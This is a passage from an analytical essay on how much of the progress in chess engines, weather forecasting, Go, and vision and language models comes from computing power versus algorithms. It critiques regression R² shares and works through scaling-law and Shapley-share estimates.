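Rebel's gain of 274 points is a small difference between two large ratings. The old rating comes from the Swedish list and the modern one from CCRL, and a 100-point mismatch between the lists would change the gain by more than a third. However, Fritz 5.32's gain of 57 points also suggests that old engines gained only modestly from faster machines. If the K6-2 was the 450 MHz model on the Swedish list, Fritz's gain was about 49 points per doubling of clock speed.

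### Winning in 1995 and winning in 2015

A LessWrong comment on Hippke's graphs, apparently written by Christiano, makes the comparison in both directions over a longer period. To win the 1995 world computer championship, a team with modern software could have spent about 50 times less on compute than the winner, and a team with modern hardware could have spent well over 1,000 times less. By that measure, hardware progress looks several times as important as software progress. If the target is instead the strength of programs in 2015, software is far more important, according to the comment, because the old programs barely scale up to that level.

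Hippke's data support the hardware figure. Stockfish searches 6,200 positions a second on the 1995 Pentium, 10 million on a desktop processor from 2013 (about 1,600 times as many) and 71 million on one from 2021 (about 11,500 times as many). Hippke tried to compare only processors that cost less than $1,000.

The 50-fold saving is plausible but much less certain. Rebel's 2415 points can stand in for the strength of a champion of the time. Stockfish 8 reaches 2439 by examining 17,000 positions per move, which would probably take Rebel's Pentium a little over two seconds. The saving is nearly 80-fold if Rebel had three minutes per move, as in classical tournament play, but only about tenfold if it had 22.5 seconds. For a 50-fold saving, Rebel would have needed just under two minutes per move.

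Rebel would have to gain another 613 Elo points on modern hardware to match the later target, Stockfish 8, which dates from 2016. At 36 points per doubling of compute, that takes 17 doublings, or about 140,000 times the compute, and more if Rebel's returns keep diminishing. With hardware growth of 1,600-fold in both cases, software's share of the combined gain on a log scale is 35% for the 1995 target and 62% for the later one.

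No one has run a 1990s program with that much compute, so the second number is an extrapolation.

One reply to the comment gives a toy model of the pattern. Suppose a rating rises with the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, plus a steady yearly gain from software. If compute grows exponentially, hardware's yearly contribution shrinks as 1/t, where t is time, while software's stays the same. Hardware therefore contributes most of the gain early on and software most of it later, even though compute keeps growing at the same exponential rate and software adds the same amount each year.

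### Splitting the rating points

Most older estimates for chess don't match programs at unequal speeds. Grace, as Hernandez and Brown describe, took the value of a hardware doubling from the literature, multiplied it by the number of doublings, and credited software with the remaining improvement. The result depends heavily on the value used for a doubling.

A post in *Computer chess progress over say the last 20 years?* attributes 600 Elo points gained between 2003 and 2016 to software and about 500 to hardware, which makes software's share a little over half. The hardware figure assumes that speed doubled every 18 months and that each doubling added 60 points. Software's share would be 74% if each doubling added 24 points, as it did for Stockfish 8 on fast machines, and 41% if each added 101 points, the figure from the middle of Stockfish 8's range.

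Adamczewski (2022) held clock speed fixed and measured how much chess engines had improved. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, he found that hardware was roughly twice as important as software in explaining historical progress. That would put software's share at about a third, but their summary gives no margin of error.

Newer processors do more work in each cycle, so hardware performance can differ even at the same clock speed. In Koch and colleagues' solver tests, hardware speed differed 20-fold while clock speed differed only four- or fivefold. If Adamczewski's engines ran on processors of different generations, some of the hardware gain would have counted as software progress, and hardware's real share of the improvement would be above two-thirds.

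Another comparison gives the same two-to-one ratio of hardware to software gains. VandeWettering (2014), in *Are improvements in computer chess due mostly to hardware or software?*, reports a test by Bob Hyatt, who wrote the program Crafty. Fifteen years of changes to Crafty added 360 Elo points, and Hyatt estimated that doubling hardware speed added about 80, so software accounted for a third of the total gain. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* puts the overall improvement in chess programs at around 50 points a year over four decades. It describes estimates of hardware's share as very noisy but consistent with about half.

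Estimates that start later tend to attribute more of the progress to software. Jouni (2022), in *Software vs hardware*, reports an estimate from the Stockfish community that between 2010 and 2022 software reduced the compute needed by a factor of 400, while top processors became 10 times faster. On a log scale, software's share of the combined gain is 72%. Starting late excludes the decades when machines were slow and each doubling of speed added 100 Elo points or more. It also gives more weight to the arrival of neural networks, whose training compute isn't reflected in the speed of play.

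### Compute during play and compute for training

A conventional engine such as Stockfish 8 searches through possible continuations during the game and scores the resulting positions with a formula that people wrote and tuned. AlphaZero scores positions with a neural network that it trained beforehand by playing against itself. Since 2020, Stockfish has combined a fast search with a small neural network called NNUE. *Estimating Idea Production* shows a jump in Stockfish's efficiency when NNUE arrived. In *The SSDF Chess Engine Rating List, 2022-01* (2022), a version of the engine Komodo with such a network scored more than 100 points above the best version without one.

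If we count only the compute used during play, everything the network learned is counted as a software improvement. In Hippke's match between Rebel and Stockfish 13 on the same laptop, Stockfish needed 0.026 seconds to play as well as Rebel did in 21 seconds. This 800-fold reduction leaves out the compute used to train Stockfish's network. The LessWrong comment avoided this problem by using Stockfish 8, which has no neural network.

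Even Stockfish 8 has some of these costs. Its developers tested changes by playing huge numbers of games on Fishtest, a network of volunteers' computers, and a team in 1995 couldn't have afforded that much computing. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Christiano raised the same concern about opening books and endgame tables, which store the results of earlier computation. He wanted to exclude them, or at least measure their effect, if the old program's developers couldn't have paid for that computation.

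Training compute and compute per move can be added only for a stated number of moves. If training takes T operations, each move takes c, and people use the engine for n moves, the average is c + T/n operations per move. If a hypothetical engine has T = 10²⁰ and c = 10¹¹, and an older engine needs 10¹³ operations per move to match it, the new engine uses 100 times fewer operations during play. Over ten million moves, training adds as many operations per move as the old engine's search uses, so the overall saving disappears. Over a billion moves, the new engine uses 50 times fewer operations, including training.

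Position counts can't be used to compare compute across the two designs, because a large network uses far more computation on each position. ChessBase's *komodo and ginkgo are 2022 world champions* reports that the neural engine Leela Chess Zero went undefeated and scored 6.5 out of 10 at the 2022 computer championships, despite examining fewer positions per second. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2022-05* (2022) also ranks Leela first, 15 points ahead of Stockfish 13, but with Leela running on a graphics card. On an ordinary processor, Stockfish can do better. Hippke found that Leela reached about 3,000 points on a 200 MHz Pentium, and that Stockfish 8 needed only half as much compute for the same rating.

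Old machines may also lack the memory to hold a large network. One poster in the 2025 forum thread *The future of computer chess* would count an advance as software only if it fits in the 64 kilobytes of program memory that chess computers had in the early 1990s, a limit that would exclude almost everything a network learns.

The disagreement is sharper in Go. A commenter on Christiano's post reports that KataGo, a neural Go program, plays at about 2300 points on one processor core with a single trial line of play per move, while older programs can't reach that level even on large clusters. The software saving in compute used during play is therefore very large. The commenter still credits hardware, arguing that the search methods are old and that new chips made it practical to train the networks. Christiano replied that better network designs and training methods are still algorithmic improvements.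 Dividing the credit between hardware and software would require measuring how much training compute those improvements saved, separately from the compute saved at each move.

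## Regressions of performance on computing power

Thompson and colleagues attribute a much larger share of the improvement in chess to computing power than most engine tests suggest. They collected figures on the performance and computing power of systems in five fields, rather than playing old programs against new ones. They then fitted a straight line to the data in each field and estimated computing power's contribution from how closely the systems follow that line.

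### From a production function to one variable

A production function is an economist's formula for how much output a set of inputs will yield. Thompson and colleagues use the form

Y = A × L^α × K^β × IT^γ

where Y is performance, L is labour, K is capital other than computers, IT is computing power, and A is a productivity multiplier that includes better algorithms. Each exponent measures how strongly output responds to an input. With γ = 0.05, for example, ten times as much computing power raises output by 12%. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

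log Y = log A + α log L + β log K + γ log IT

They argue that labour and ordinary capital changed too slowly to matter. NOAA, the US weather agency, had nearly 13,000 employees in 1997 and 11,000 in 2015, while its computing power grew by about half every year. That leaves two fast-growing inputs, computing power and A. But they have no measure of A, so computing power is the only input in their regression. Everything else goes into the constant or the residual, which is the gap between a system's performance and the fitted line.

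Thompson and colleagues define the contribution of computing power in their theory as the extra performance per unit of computing power multiplied by the growth in computing power, but they report R². Manso treats the two as the same in a footnote to a 2021 thesis, which is an early version of the study. The abstract of the later paper describes the R² values as the percentage of "performance improvements" that computing power explains, and MIT News repeated that description.

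The table gives the main results. The last column comes from a second set of regressions, in which performance is also on a logarithmic scale.

| Field and output | Measure of computing power | Change per tenfold increase | Observations | R² | R² with logged output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, Elo | Positions examined per second | +242 points | 31 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Go, Elo | FLOP per second | +246 points | 104 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
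| Protein structure, GDT_TS | Total operations | +6.7 points | 5 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| BP's drilling success, trend removed | FLOP per second, company's computers | +43 percentage points | 33 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Temperature error, 3 days ahead | FLOP per second, whole computing centre | −0.33 °F | 22 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Temperature error, 7 days ahead | FLOP per second, whole computing centre | −0.30 °F | 18 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

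Forecasts for four, five and six days ahead fall between the two weather rows, with R² values of 0.90, 0.92 and 0.76.

### The scale of the output

The production function implies that output should be logged, but the published range of 49% to 94% comes from regressions with unlogged output. Thompson and colleagues prefer the unlogged form because they find that exponential growth in computing power brings linear improvement. With logged output, the range would be 63% to 92%.

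The choice of rating scale matters most for the comparison between chess and Go. On the ordinary Elo scale, the R² for chess is 39 percentage points higher than for Go. With logged ratings, the difference is 17 points. Manso's thesis, which used 109 Go observations for this regression instead of 104, reports an R² of 0.77 for logged Go ratings, only three points below chess.

Taking the logarithm of an Elo rating is hard to justify, because the scale has no natural zero. Adding a constant to every rating would change R², and a large enough constant would make the logarithm almost a straight line over the range of real ratings and bring the R² for chess back to about 0.88. The logged form also implies that a tenfold increase in computing power adds about 120 points to a program rated 1000 and 370 to one rated 3000, whereas Hippke's engine experiments found that each doubling adds less as programs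 get stronger.

The unlogged scale avoids the problem of the arbitrary zero, since shifting or rescaling a score doesn't change R². But it still depends on the assumption that Elo points are the right unit. The same programs would give a different R² if performance were measured as the expected result against a fixed opponent.

### What counts as computing power

The inputs differ even more than the outputs. The chess regression measures computing power in positions per second, which depends partly on software. If programmers rewrite an engine so that it examines twice as many positions per second on the same machine, its measured computing power doubles, and the regression attributes the gain to hardware. A program that evaluates each position more carefully examines fewer per second, so its measured computing power is lower on the same machine.

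Manso found positions per second for 35 chess programs and estimated it for eight more from either the processor's speed in instructions per second or how many moves ahead the program searches. Search depth is a poor proxy for hardware, because a program that skips unpromising moves can look further ahead on the same machine. Converting its depth into positions per second counts that improvement as extra computing power.

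For Go, Manso added up the theoretical speed of all the processors a program used. He derived most of the ratings from ranks and handicap stones, using his own formula and then the European Go Federation's scale. That scale stops at 2,940 for the highest professional rank, so for stronger programs he used the ratings that their developers reported. AlphaGo Zero's rating is above 5,000 on its developers' scale. Thompson and colleagues put the human champion at 3,800, which suggests that the two scales don't match at the top. Combining them may explain some of the scatter in the Go data.

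The weather figure is the total capacity of NOAA's computers, including capacity not used to calculate temperatures. Thompson and colleagues defend this measure by arguing that the time allowed for each forecast has stayed about the same, so the computation per forecast should have grown in proportion to the centre's capacity. The protein figure is the total computation used, calculated by multiplying the number of processors by their speed and running time.

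### Drilling success after removing a trend

The drilling result covers only one oil company's offshore exploratory wells. Thompson and colleagues had planned to study four companies, but they dropped ExxonMobil and Total for lack of data and Chevron because its recorded success rate kept jumping between 0 and 100% from year to year.

Companies drill the easy sites first, so success with a given amount of computing power fell by about 14 percentage points a year. Thompson and colleagues removed this trend before measuring R², and they caution that the 85% applies only to the remaining variation.

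Removing the trend seems to have increased the variation to be explained, when it would normally reduce it. The regression's typical error is 37 percentage points. With an R² of 0.85, that implies the adjusted success rates have a standard deviation of about 94 points, assuming every observation had equal weight. Actual success rates lie between 0 and 100%, so their standard deviation can't be much above 50 points.

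Thompson and colleagues probably added 14 points back for each year that passed, which would also explain why some of their adjusted success rates exceed 100%. The adjusted rates would then rise steeply with time, as BP's computing power did. With the same errors, computing power and the time trend together could account for at most about half of the variation in BP's actual success rates.

### Why R² is not a share of growth

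Suppose the computing power used by chess programs grows tenfold every five years, and each tenfold increase adds 100 Elo points. Better algorithms add another 20 points every year. Over 30 years, computing power and algorithms each add 600 points, half of the total gain.

A regression on computing power alone gives a different answer. Ratings rise by 1,200 points while computing power grows by six factors of ten, so the fitted slope is 200 points per tenfold increase, twice the true effect. All the programs lie exactly on the line, and R² is 100%. In general, if algorithms add a points a year and computing power grows by g factors of ten a year, the fitted slope is

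b + a / g

where b is the true effect of a tenfold increase. The second term is the work of algorithms. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias, and collecting more programs from the same steady history would not reduce it.

R² can also understate the share of growth that comes from computing power. Suppose algorithms never improve, but each year half the programs come from strong teams and play 175 points above the average, while the other half play 175 points below it. Computing power is then responsible for all the growth, but R² is only about 50%, because the regression doesn't account for differences between teams.

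This may be part of the reason that Go has a lower R² than chess. The standard error around the fitted line is 396 points for Go programs and 180 for chess programs. If chess programs scattered as widely as Go programs, with the same slope and the same range of computing power, the R² for chess would be about 60%. The scatter includes differences between teams and errors in converting ranks to ratings, neither of which is progress over time.

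Under the study's own theory, multiplying the slope by the yearly growth in computing power gives a more direct measure of how much that growth contributed. In chess, computing power grew by 0.14 factors of ten a year. At 242 Elo points per factor of ten, that gives 34 of the 37.6 points that programs gained per year, or 90%. In Go, growth of 0.29 factors of ten a year at 246 points each gives 71 of 84 points, or 85%. The Go calculation is rough because the yearly gain in ratings is measured from the 1970s, while the figures for computing power start in 1990. Even so, this measure reduces the difference between the two games from 39 percentage points to about five.

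Neither percentage measures the effect of computing power alone, because both are calculated from the inflated slope. In the invented chess history, the same calculation would give 100% when the correct answer is 50%.

### The case for the larger figure

Thompson and colleagues write in their conclusion that the share for computing power implicitly includes the changes in algorithms needed to harness it, so they do not claim to have isolated the effect of hardware. Manso's thesis gives the example of an algorithm that is less efficient but performs better once it has enough computing power. Similarly, doubling the resolution of a weather forecast in all three dimensions takes eight times the computation, so a finer grid is of little use without a faster computer.

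On this reading, R² measures computing power together with the software that depends on it, which is close to the adaptation to bigger machines that Christiano wanted to separate out. But a regression can't distinguish software that needs faster machines from software that merely appeared at the same time. Modern chess engines beat old ones even on old hardware, so at least some of the progress in chess came from software that didn't need faster machines. Weather forecasts may also have improved because of better satellites and more weather stations. To the extent that these arrived steadily, the regression attributes their effect to computing power.

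In Go, an algorithmic improvement and a jump in computing power came almost together. Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a move by playing out many possible continuations, brought a large improvement in 2006. In 2008, the developers of MoGo, which used this method, began running it on supercomputers. The method suits large machines, so some of its benefit depends on computing power. But it also helped on smaller machines, and we can't tell how much from ratings and computing power alone.

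Thompson and colleagues also defend their causal language, relying on experiments within each field rather than on the regressions. NOAA, for instance, can let its computer work for two hours on a forecast due in one, to find out what a machine twice as fast would achieve. It then includes the results in its requests for funding. Thompson and colleagues note that chess may be an exception after 1997, because the cost of the computers fell and developers may have taken less care to prove that extra power improved play. Their other argument is that organisations would hardly have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on these computers if the extra power didn't help.

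These are good reasons to believe that more computing power improves performance, but they don't establish how much of the past improvement it caused. The published slopes come from the historical data. Measuring computing power's contribution would require slopes from the experiments, with the algorithm held fixed.

The paper contains one set of such experiments, the Rosetta@home tests of a single protein-folding method. R² was 0.77 for hard proteins, 0.84 for medium ones and 0.97 for easy ones, similar to the values in the main table. But according to the paper's table, a tenfold increase in computing power added less than one GDT_TS point in each case, compared with 6.7 in the regression across different systems. Thompson and colleagues remark that the high R² is unsurprising when nothing else changes, and these results show that a high R² is compatible with a very small effect.

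### Adding time to the regression

The obvious remedy is to add the year as a second input:

performance = constant + b × log₁₀(computing power) + a × year

The coefficient a would then measure steady algorithmic progress, and b would measure the effect of computing power among systems of the same date. The method cannot separate these effects in the invented chess history, because computing power is an exact function of the year. A gain of 100 points per tenfold increase in computing power plus 20 points a year fits the data perfectly, but so does 200 points per tenfold increase with no yearly gain, or 40 points a year with no effect from computing power.

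Real data are less extreme, but computing power is still closely correlated with the year in most of these fields. This collinearity makes the separate coefficients imprecise. If the year accounts for a fraction R² of the variation in log computing power, adding the year to the regression multiplies the standard error of b by 1/√(1 − R²), provided the scatter around the line stays the same. The next table applies this formula to the published fits of computing power against time. Those fits use slightly different sets of systems from the main regressions, so the multipliers are approximate.

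| Field | R² of log computing power on year | Multiplier for the standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.88 | 2.9 |
| Go | 0.74 | 2.0 |
| Weather | 0.98 | 7.1 |
| BP's computers | 0.94 | 4.1 |
| Protein structure | 0.16 | 1.1 |

For three-day forecasts, the standard error would rise from 0.02 °F to about 0.14 °F, compared with an estimated effect of 0.33 °F. The low multiplier for proteins is not very reassuring, because the regression would estimate three coefficients from five systems.

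Collinearity also means that a regression on the year alone would fit well. In chess, computing power accounts for 88% of the variation in ratings, and the year accounts for 88% of the variation in computing power. If both figures applied to the same programs, the year alone would account for at least 58% of the variation in ratings. For three-day forecasts, the minimum is 86%. Anyone who read these values as the share of progress due to everything that improves with time, including algorithms, would find that this share and the share attributed to computing power total well over 100%.

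Two rising series can be correlated by coincidence, so in an appendix Thompson and colleagues regress the change in performance from one observation to the next on the change in log computing power. This removes a steady trend from both series.

| Field | Slope in main regression | Slope using changes | R² using changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 | 93 | 0.03 |
| Go | 246 | 209 | 0.24 |
| Protein structure | 6.7 | 7.5 | 0.95 |
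| BP's drilling success | 43 | 22 | 0.18 |
| Temperature error, 3 days ahead | −0.33 | −0.21 | 0.37 |

The Go slope falls by only 15%, although R² halves. For drilling, the slope also halves. Low R² values are normal in this kind of regression, because taking differences removes the long-run movement and keeps the noise. Thompson and colleagues point out that the test is also severe, because it measures an immediate effect when developers may need years to make full use of new machines.

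The chess row deserves little weight. It uses 82 observations, although the main regression has only 31 programs, and its typical error of 1,767 Elo points is more than half the range of the programs' ratings, which run from about 800 to 3,547. The protein row has only four observations.

### More variety at each date

A time trend works better when systems of the same age use very different amounts of compute, as they do in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026). Its 809 language models came out within two and a half years, and models at the 95th percentile of training compute used 1,321 times as much as those at the 5th. The paper regresses the log-odds of each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, on the logarithm of its training compute, with separate terms for the developer and for three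 release periods. Replacing the three periods with quarters or a smooth time trend hardly changed the results.

Their results also show that a factor's share of the variance in scores can differ greatly from its share of the growth in scores. Compute accounts for 32% of the variance across all the models. But from Llama 2 70B, the best early model, to GPT-4.5, the best late one, the log-odds rose by 2.5, while the increase in compute alone predicts a rise of 2.9. Compute accounts for more than the whole gain because GPT-4.5 scored lower than its compute, date and developer would predict.

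The compute figure for GPT-4.5 is an outside estimate. When Mertens and colleagues excluded models with such estimates, DeepSeek V3 became the best of the late models. Its published score implies a gain of about 1.8 in log-odds, of which extra compute predicts 1.5, or roughly 80%.

Even in these regressions, the estimate of progress over time depends on which models are in the sample. Across all 809 models, algorithms that developers share reduced the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 7.5 between the first period and the last. The published coefficients imply a factor of only 2.2 among the 122 models from major developers, but 51 among the larger half of those models. The estimated effect of compute is also about half as big for these larger models as for all 122. Larger models may really differ in this way, or the regression may be attributing some of the effect of extra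 compute to the release date.

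## Scaling-law fits and Shapley shares for vision and language

Erdil and Besiroglu (image classifiers) and Ho and colleagues (language models) also include the year in a regression, but they fit a scaling law instead of a straight line. In these fits, a year of algorithmic progress has the same effect as multiplying compute or training data by a fixed factor, and the doubling time can be calculated from the coefficients.

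### A loss equation with a time trend

Ho and colleagues' starting point is a scaling law for a language model's loss L, which is the logarithm of its perplexity:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training dataset. E is the loss that no model can remove. The second term is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from having limited data. To represent algorithmic progress, Ho and colleagues replace N and D with effective amounts that grow with the publication year Y, counted from a reference year Y₀:

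N_eff = N × e^(n(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(d(Y − Y₀))

Effective data doubles when d(Y − Y₀) reaches ln 2, so its doubling time is ln 2 / d years. Training compute is roughly 6ND, so the growth rates n and d add, and effective compute doubles every ln 2 / (n + d) years.

The regression estimates how fast each term of the loss shrinks per year, and dividing that rate by the term's exponent gives n or d. In the newest version of the paper (NeurIPS 2024), the data term shrinks at a rate of 0.038 a year and has an exponent of 0.030, so d is 1.27. The parameter term hardly changes with the year, so n is close to zero. The doubling time is therefore about ln 2 / 1.27 = 0.55 years, or 6.6 months. Ho and colleagues report 6.1 months, the median from refitting the equation to 100 resamples of the data.

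The 8.4-month figure comes from the March 2024 version. That version's coefficients are 0.036 and 0.040 for data and 0.004 and 0.068 for parameters, which give growth rates of 0.90 and 0.06 and a doubling time of 8.7 months. Ho and colleagues later rechecked their data and corrected some errors. They describe the resulting change as well within the uncertainty they had already reported.

Both versions use 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, tested on Penn Treebank (mostly news text) and two collections of Wikipedia articles. The researchers had gathered over 400 models, but many lacked a parameter count, a dataset size or a comparable perplexity. The main fit also keeps at most three models from any one paper. The researchers compared about 90 variants of the equation by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss from the rest. The chosen variant accounts for about 91% of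 the variation in the left-out losses.

This equation assumes that a year of progress multiplies effective data by the same factor for small and large models. Ho and colleagues also tried variants in which algorithms change the exponents, which would make progress depend on scale. A variant with only this kind of progress predicted the left-out models about as poorly as one with no algorithmic progress. This gives some support for a constant factor, but about 80% of the models with known compute fall between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 operations, well below the largest training runs of 2023.

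### Two logistic terms for images

Erdil and Besiroglu model accuracy as σ(C) × σ(D), the product of two S-shaped (logistic) curves. With their estimates filled in, the two inputs are

C = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute)

D = 1.783 + 0.019 × (year − 2012) + 0.063 × ln(images)

where compute and images are multiples of the amounts that AlexNet used. For AlexNet itself, both logarithms are zero and the predicted accuracy is 0.71 × 0.86, or 61%, close to its actual 63%. When both factors are near 1, the error is approximately the sum of a compute term and a data term, the same shape as the loss equation for language.

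One year adds 0.159 to C, as much as multiplying compute by e^(0.159/0.154), or 2.8. The doubling time is ln 2 × 0.154 / 0.159 = 0.67 years, or 8.1 months, and refitting to resampled data gives a mean of 8.95 months. The paper also reports this progress as an expansion of effective compute by about 101% a year, a continuously compounded rate that multiplies effective compute by 2.7 each year rather than doubling it.

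The data include 124 classifiers, with at most three from each paper. Erdil and Besiroglu excluded networks designed by automated search because they expected these to scale differently. That rule would exclude EfficientNet, the network Hernandez and Brown used to calculate their 44-fold saving in compute.

Most algorithmic progress in the vision fit raises effective compute, while nearly all of it in the language fit raises effective data. I wouldn't conclude from this that researchers in the two fields worked on different problems, because the language equation has no compute term, only parameters and data. Refits of the language equation that give a faster yearly rate for data also tend to give a slower one for parameters. Neither rate can be reliably distinguished from zero, though the combined rate is much better determined.

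### What the time trend counts as an algorithm

Both fits count as algorithmic progress any improvement over time that their measured inputs don't explain. For language, this includes gains from better training data. Ho and colleagues cite a replication of a GPT-3 model with 1.3 billion parameters, in which adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to a training set of fixed size reduced perplexity on Wikipedia articles from 8.27 to 5.59. They estimate that a year of algorithmic progress reduces perplexity by around 10%, so the change in data had the same effect as nearly four years of progress.

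The trend also includes gains from longer contexts, which let models use more of the preceding text to predict each token. Ho and colleagues roughly estimate that the yearly reduction in loss from longer contexts is 10% to 60% of the reduction from algorithmic progress. They treat longer contexts as a form of algorithmic progress, which is reasonable if new methods made them practical. But predicting a token is easier with more preceding text, so part of the gain may come from how researchers run the test.

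### Working out a Shapley share

The effects of scale and algorithms don't add up in either formula, so the credit assigned to each depends on which is changed first. Both studies therefore average over the possible orders to get Shapley shares.

As an example using the newest language coefficients, suppose the old model has the parameter count and dataset size that the fit uses as its starting point. The new model comes nine years later, with 25,000 times as many parameters and 300,000 times as many training tokens. The example treats these two increases as a single input, scale, and sets E and n to zero.

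| | Perplexity | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Old algorithms, small scale | 106.97 | 4.67 |
| New algorithms, small scale | 56.47 | 4.03 |
| Old algorithms, large scale | 13.14 | 2.58 |
| New algorithms, large scale | 8.48 | 2.14 |

Perplexity falls by 98.49 in total. If algorithms improve first, they reduce it by 50.50, or 51% of the total. If scale increases first, perplexity drops to 13.14, and algorithms then reduce it by another 4.66, or 5% of the total. The average of the two algorithmic reductions is 27.58, which gives algorithms a Shapley share of 28%.

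Measuring the same four models by loss gives algorithms a smaller Shapley share. Loss falls by 2.53 in total, of which algorithms contribute 0.64 (25%) if they are added first and 0.44 (17%) if they are added second, so their Shapley share is 21%. The share is seven percentage points lower only because loss is the logarithm of the score.

The number of inputs can also affect the Shapley shares. If parameters and data count separately, there are six possible orders, and algorithms come first in a third of them instead of half. The algorithms' share of the fall in perplexity drops from 28% to 24%, but their share of the fall in loss stays at 21%.

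### The published shares

Erdil and Besiroglu calculated Shapley shares for steps between well-known image classifiers. In the table, ResNet-50 and ResNeXt-101 were trained on as many images as AlexNet, while ViT-H/14 and ViT-e are large vision transformers trained on many more. The last column gives the shares when accuracy is converted to log-odds.

| Step | Algorithms | Compute | Data | Algorithms, in log-odds |
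|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet-50 | 64.9% | 35.1% | no change | 65.0% |
| AlexNet to ResNeXt-101 | 70.6% | 29.3% | no change | 70.6% |
| AlexNet to ViT-H/14 | 43.7% | 44.4% | 11.9% | 43.0% |
| ResNeXt-101 to ViT-e | 30.3% | 41.6% | 28.1% | 28.9% |

Epoch AI summarises the study as attributing roughly 45% of progress to compute, 45% to algorithms and 10% to data. This split fits the step from AlexNet to ViT-H/14 well, but not the step to ResNeXt-101, where algorithms account for 71%.

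The shares barely change when accuracy is converted to log-odds, and the fitted formula helps to explain why. Given eight years of progress, 10,000 times the compute and 240 times the images, the formula nearly reproduces the published split for ViT-H/14. Algorithms contribute 64% of the gain in accuracy if they are added first and 25% if they are added last, compared with 54% and 35% in log-odds. The average is about 44% or 45% on both scales, partly because compute and algorithms have nearly equal effects here. Two inputs with exactly equal effects would get equal credit on any scale.

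Ho and colleagues used the same method for language models. The recurrent neural network (RNN) in the table is an older design that processes text one token at a time, and the LSTM is an improved RNN.

| Step | Parameters | Data | Algorithms | Algorithms, March 2024 version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN (2012) to LSTM (2016) | 16.9% | 40.4% | 43.8% | 40.8% |
| RNN (2012) to GPT-3 (2021) | 50.2% | 26.0% | 24.4% | 18.9% |
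| LSTM (2016) to transformer (2018) | 82.6% | 0.0% | 17.9% | 20.8% |
| Transformer (2018) to GPT-2 (2019) | 56.8% | 38.2% | 5.0% | 4.9% |

In the March 2024 version, the 18.9% for GPT-3 consists of 2.1% from parameter efficiency and 16.8% from data efficiency. The newest version leaves out parameter efficiency because its share is almost always zero, so the 24.4% it reports is from data efficiency alone.

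Neither version tests whether the shares change when the output is loss rather than perplexity. The worked example allows a rough estimate, because its split of 50% for parameters, 26% for data and 24% for algorithms is almost the same as the published one for GPT-3. It suggests that measuring loss would lower algorithms' share for this step from 24% to about 21% and raise parameters' share from 50% to 55%. The ranking would stay the same, with data still slightly ahead of algorithms.

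These shares divide up predicted perplexity, which depends on a model's date rather than its design. In the step from the LSTM to the transformer, algorithms get 17.9% of the credit because the transformer came two years later, and a new LSTM published on the same day would have received as much. To measure the transformer's own contribution, Ho and colleagues fitted a separate equation that lets transformers have a lower loss than other designs of the same date and size. They estimate that the transformer reduces the removable loss by 5.4%, a compute-equivalent gain of 9.6 for a training run of 10^25 operations. The March 2024 estimate of this gain was 7.2.

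In both fields, algorithms tend to have a smaller share in later steps. This can't show that algorithmic progress slowed, because each main fit assumes a constant rate. Ho and colleagues tested that assumption for language by letting the rate change at the start of one year, trying each year from 2016 to 2020. In every case, the median estimate of the rate was higher after the change, though usually only slightly. They think the share more likely fell because spending on compute grew faster than algorithms improved. Some of the fall must also come from the length of the steps, since only about a year separates the 2018 transformer from GPT-2.

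### Similar rates but unequal shares

Algorithmic progress doubles effective compute about every nine months in vision and every 8.4 months in language, or every 6.1 months in the newest version of the language estimate. The Shapley share of algorithms also depends on how much the other inputs grew, so it can differ between domains with similar doubling times. It is 43.7% for the step from AlexNet to ViT-H/14 but only 18.9% or 24.4% for the step from the RNN to GPT-3.

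In the inputs that reproduce the published shares, compute in the vision example rises 10,000-fold in eight years, or about 3-fold a year. The product of parameters and data in the language example rises 7.5-billion-fold in nine years, or about 12-fold a year. If compute in the vision example had grown at the language example's rate, and algorithms had improved at the same rate as before, the log share of algorithms would have been 29% instead of 47%, compared with 33% in the language example. Faster growth in scale can therefore account for most of the difference between the two fields' algorithmic shares, at least on a log scale.

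The two growth rates were estimated by matching the published percentages, not taken from training records. The language figure probably overstates the growth in compute because the fit uses dataset size and ignores repeated passes over the data. A model from 2012 might have gone over its small dataset many times, in which case the fit understates its compute.

The Shapley shares also depend on which systems are compared. The increase in scale from a small research model to GPT-3 is much larger than the increase among the field's leading models in those years. If scale had grown more slowly between the two systems, the same rate of algorithmic progress would have received a larger share.

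### The second share for language models

Ho and colleagues estimate that, for the whole field between 2014 and 2023, algorithms contributed a 22,000-fold gain while physical compute grew a millionfold. These figures imply a log share of 42% for algorithms. The 22,000 is what nine years of doubling every 7.5 months would give, 7.5 months being the median doubling time across their model structures.

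Of the 12 Shapley shares in the newest version, 11 are below 42%, and half are below 15%. The Shapley share and the log share differ for the step from the RNN to GPT-3. In the worked example, the log share is 33% rather than 42%, mainly because parameters and data together grow by far more than a million-fold.

Measuring algorithmic progress by its effect on loss instead of effective compute lowers its share by another 12 points, to 21%. The log share gives equal weight to a tenfold increase in effective data and a tenfold increase in parameters. In the fitted equation, ten times the parameters reduce the parameter term by 17%, but ten times the data reduce the data term by only 7%. Algorithmic progress in this fit acts almost entirely through data, so it reduces the loss by less than its compute equivalent suggests. Using perplexity instead of loss raises the share to 24%.

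I am cautious about the size of that 12-point drop because it depends on the separate coefficients for parameters and data, which Ho and colleagues consider too unreliable to guide how developers divide their compute between the two. If developers had divided their compute optimally, the same small percentage increase in either parameters or data would reduce the loss by the same amount, and the log share would be closer to the share of the loss.

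The log share is more relevant than the Shapley share for forecasts that multiply growth in compute by growth in algorithmic efficiency, because it uses those same two quantities.

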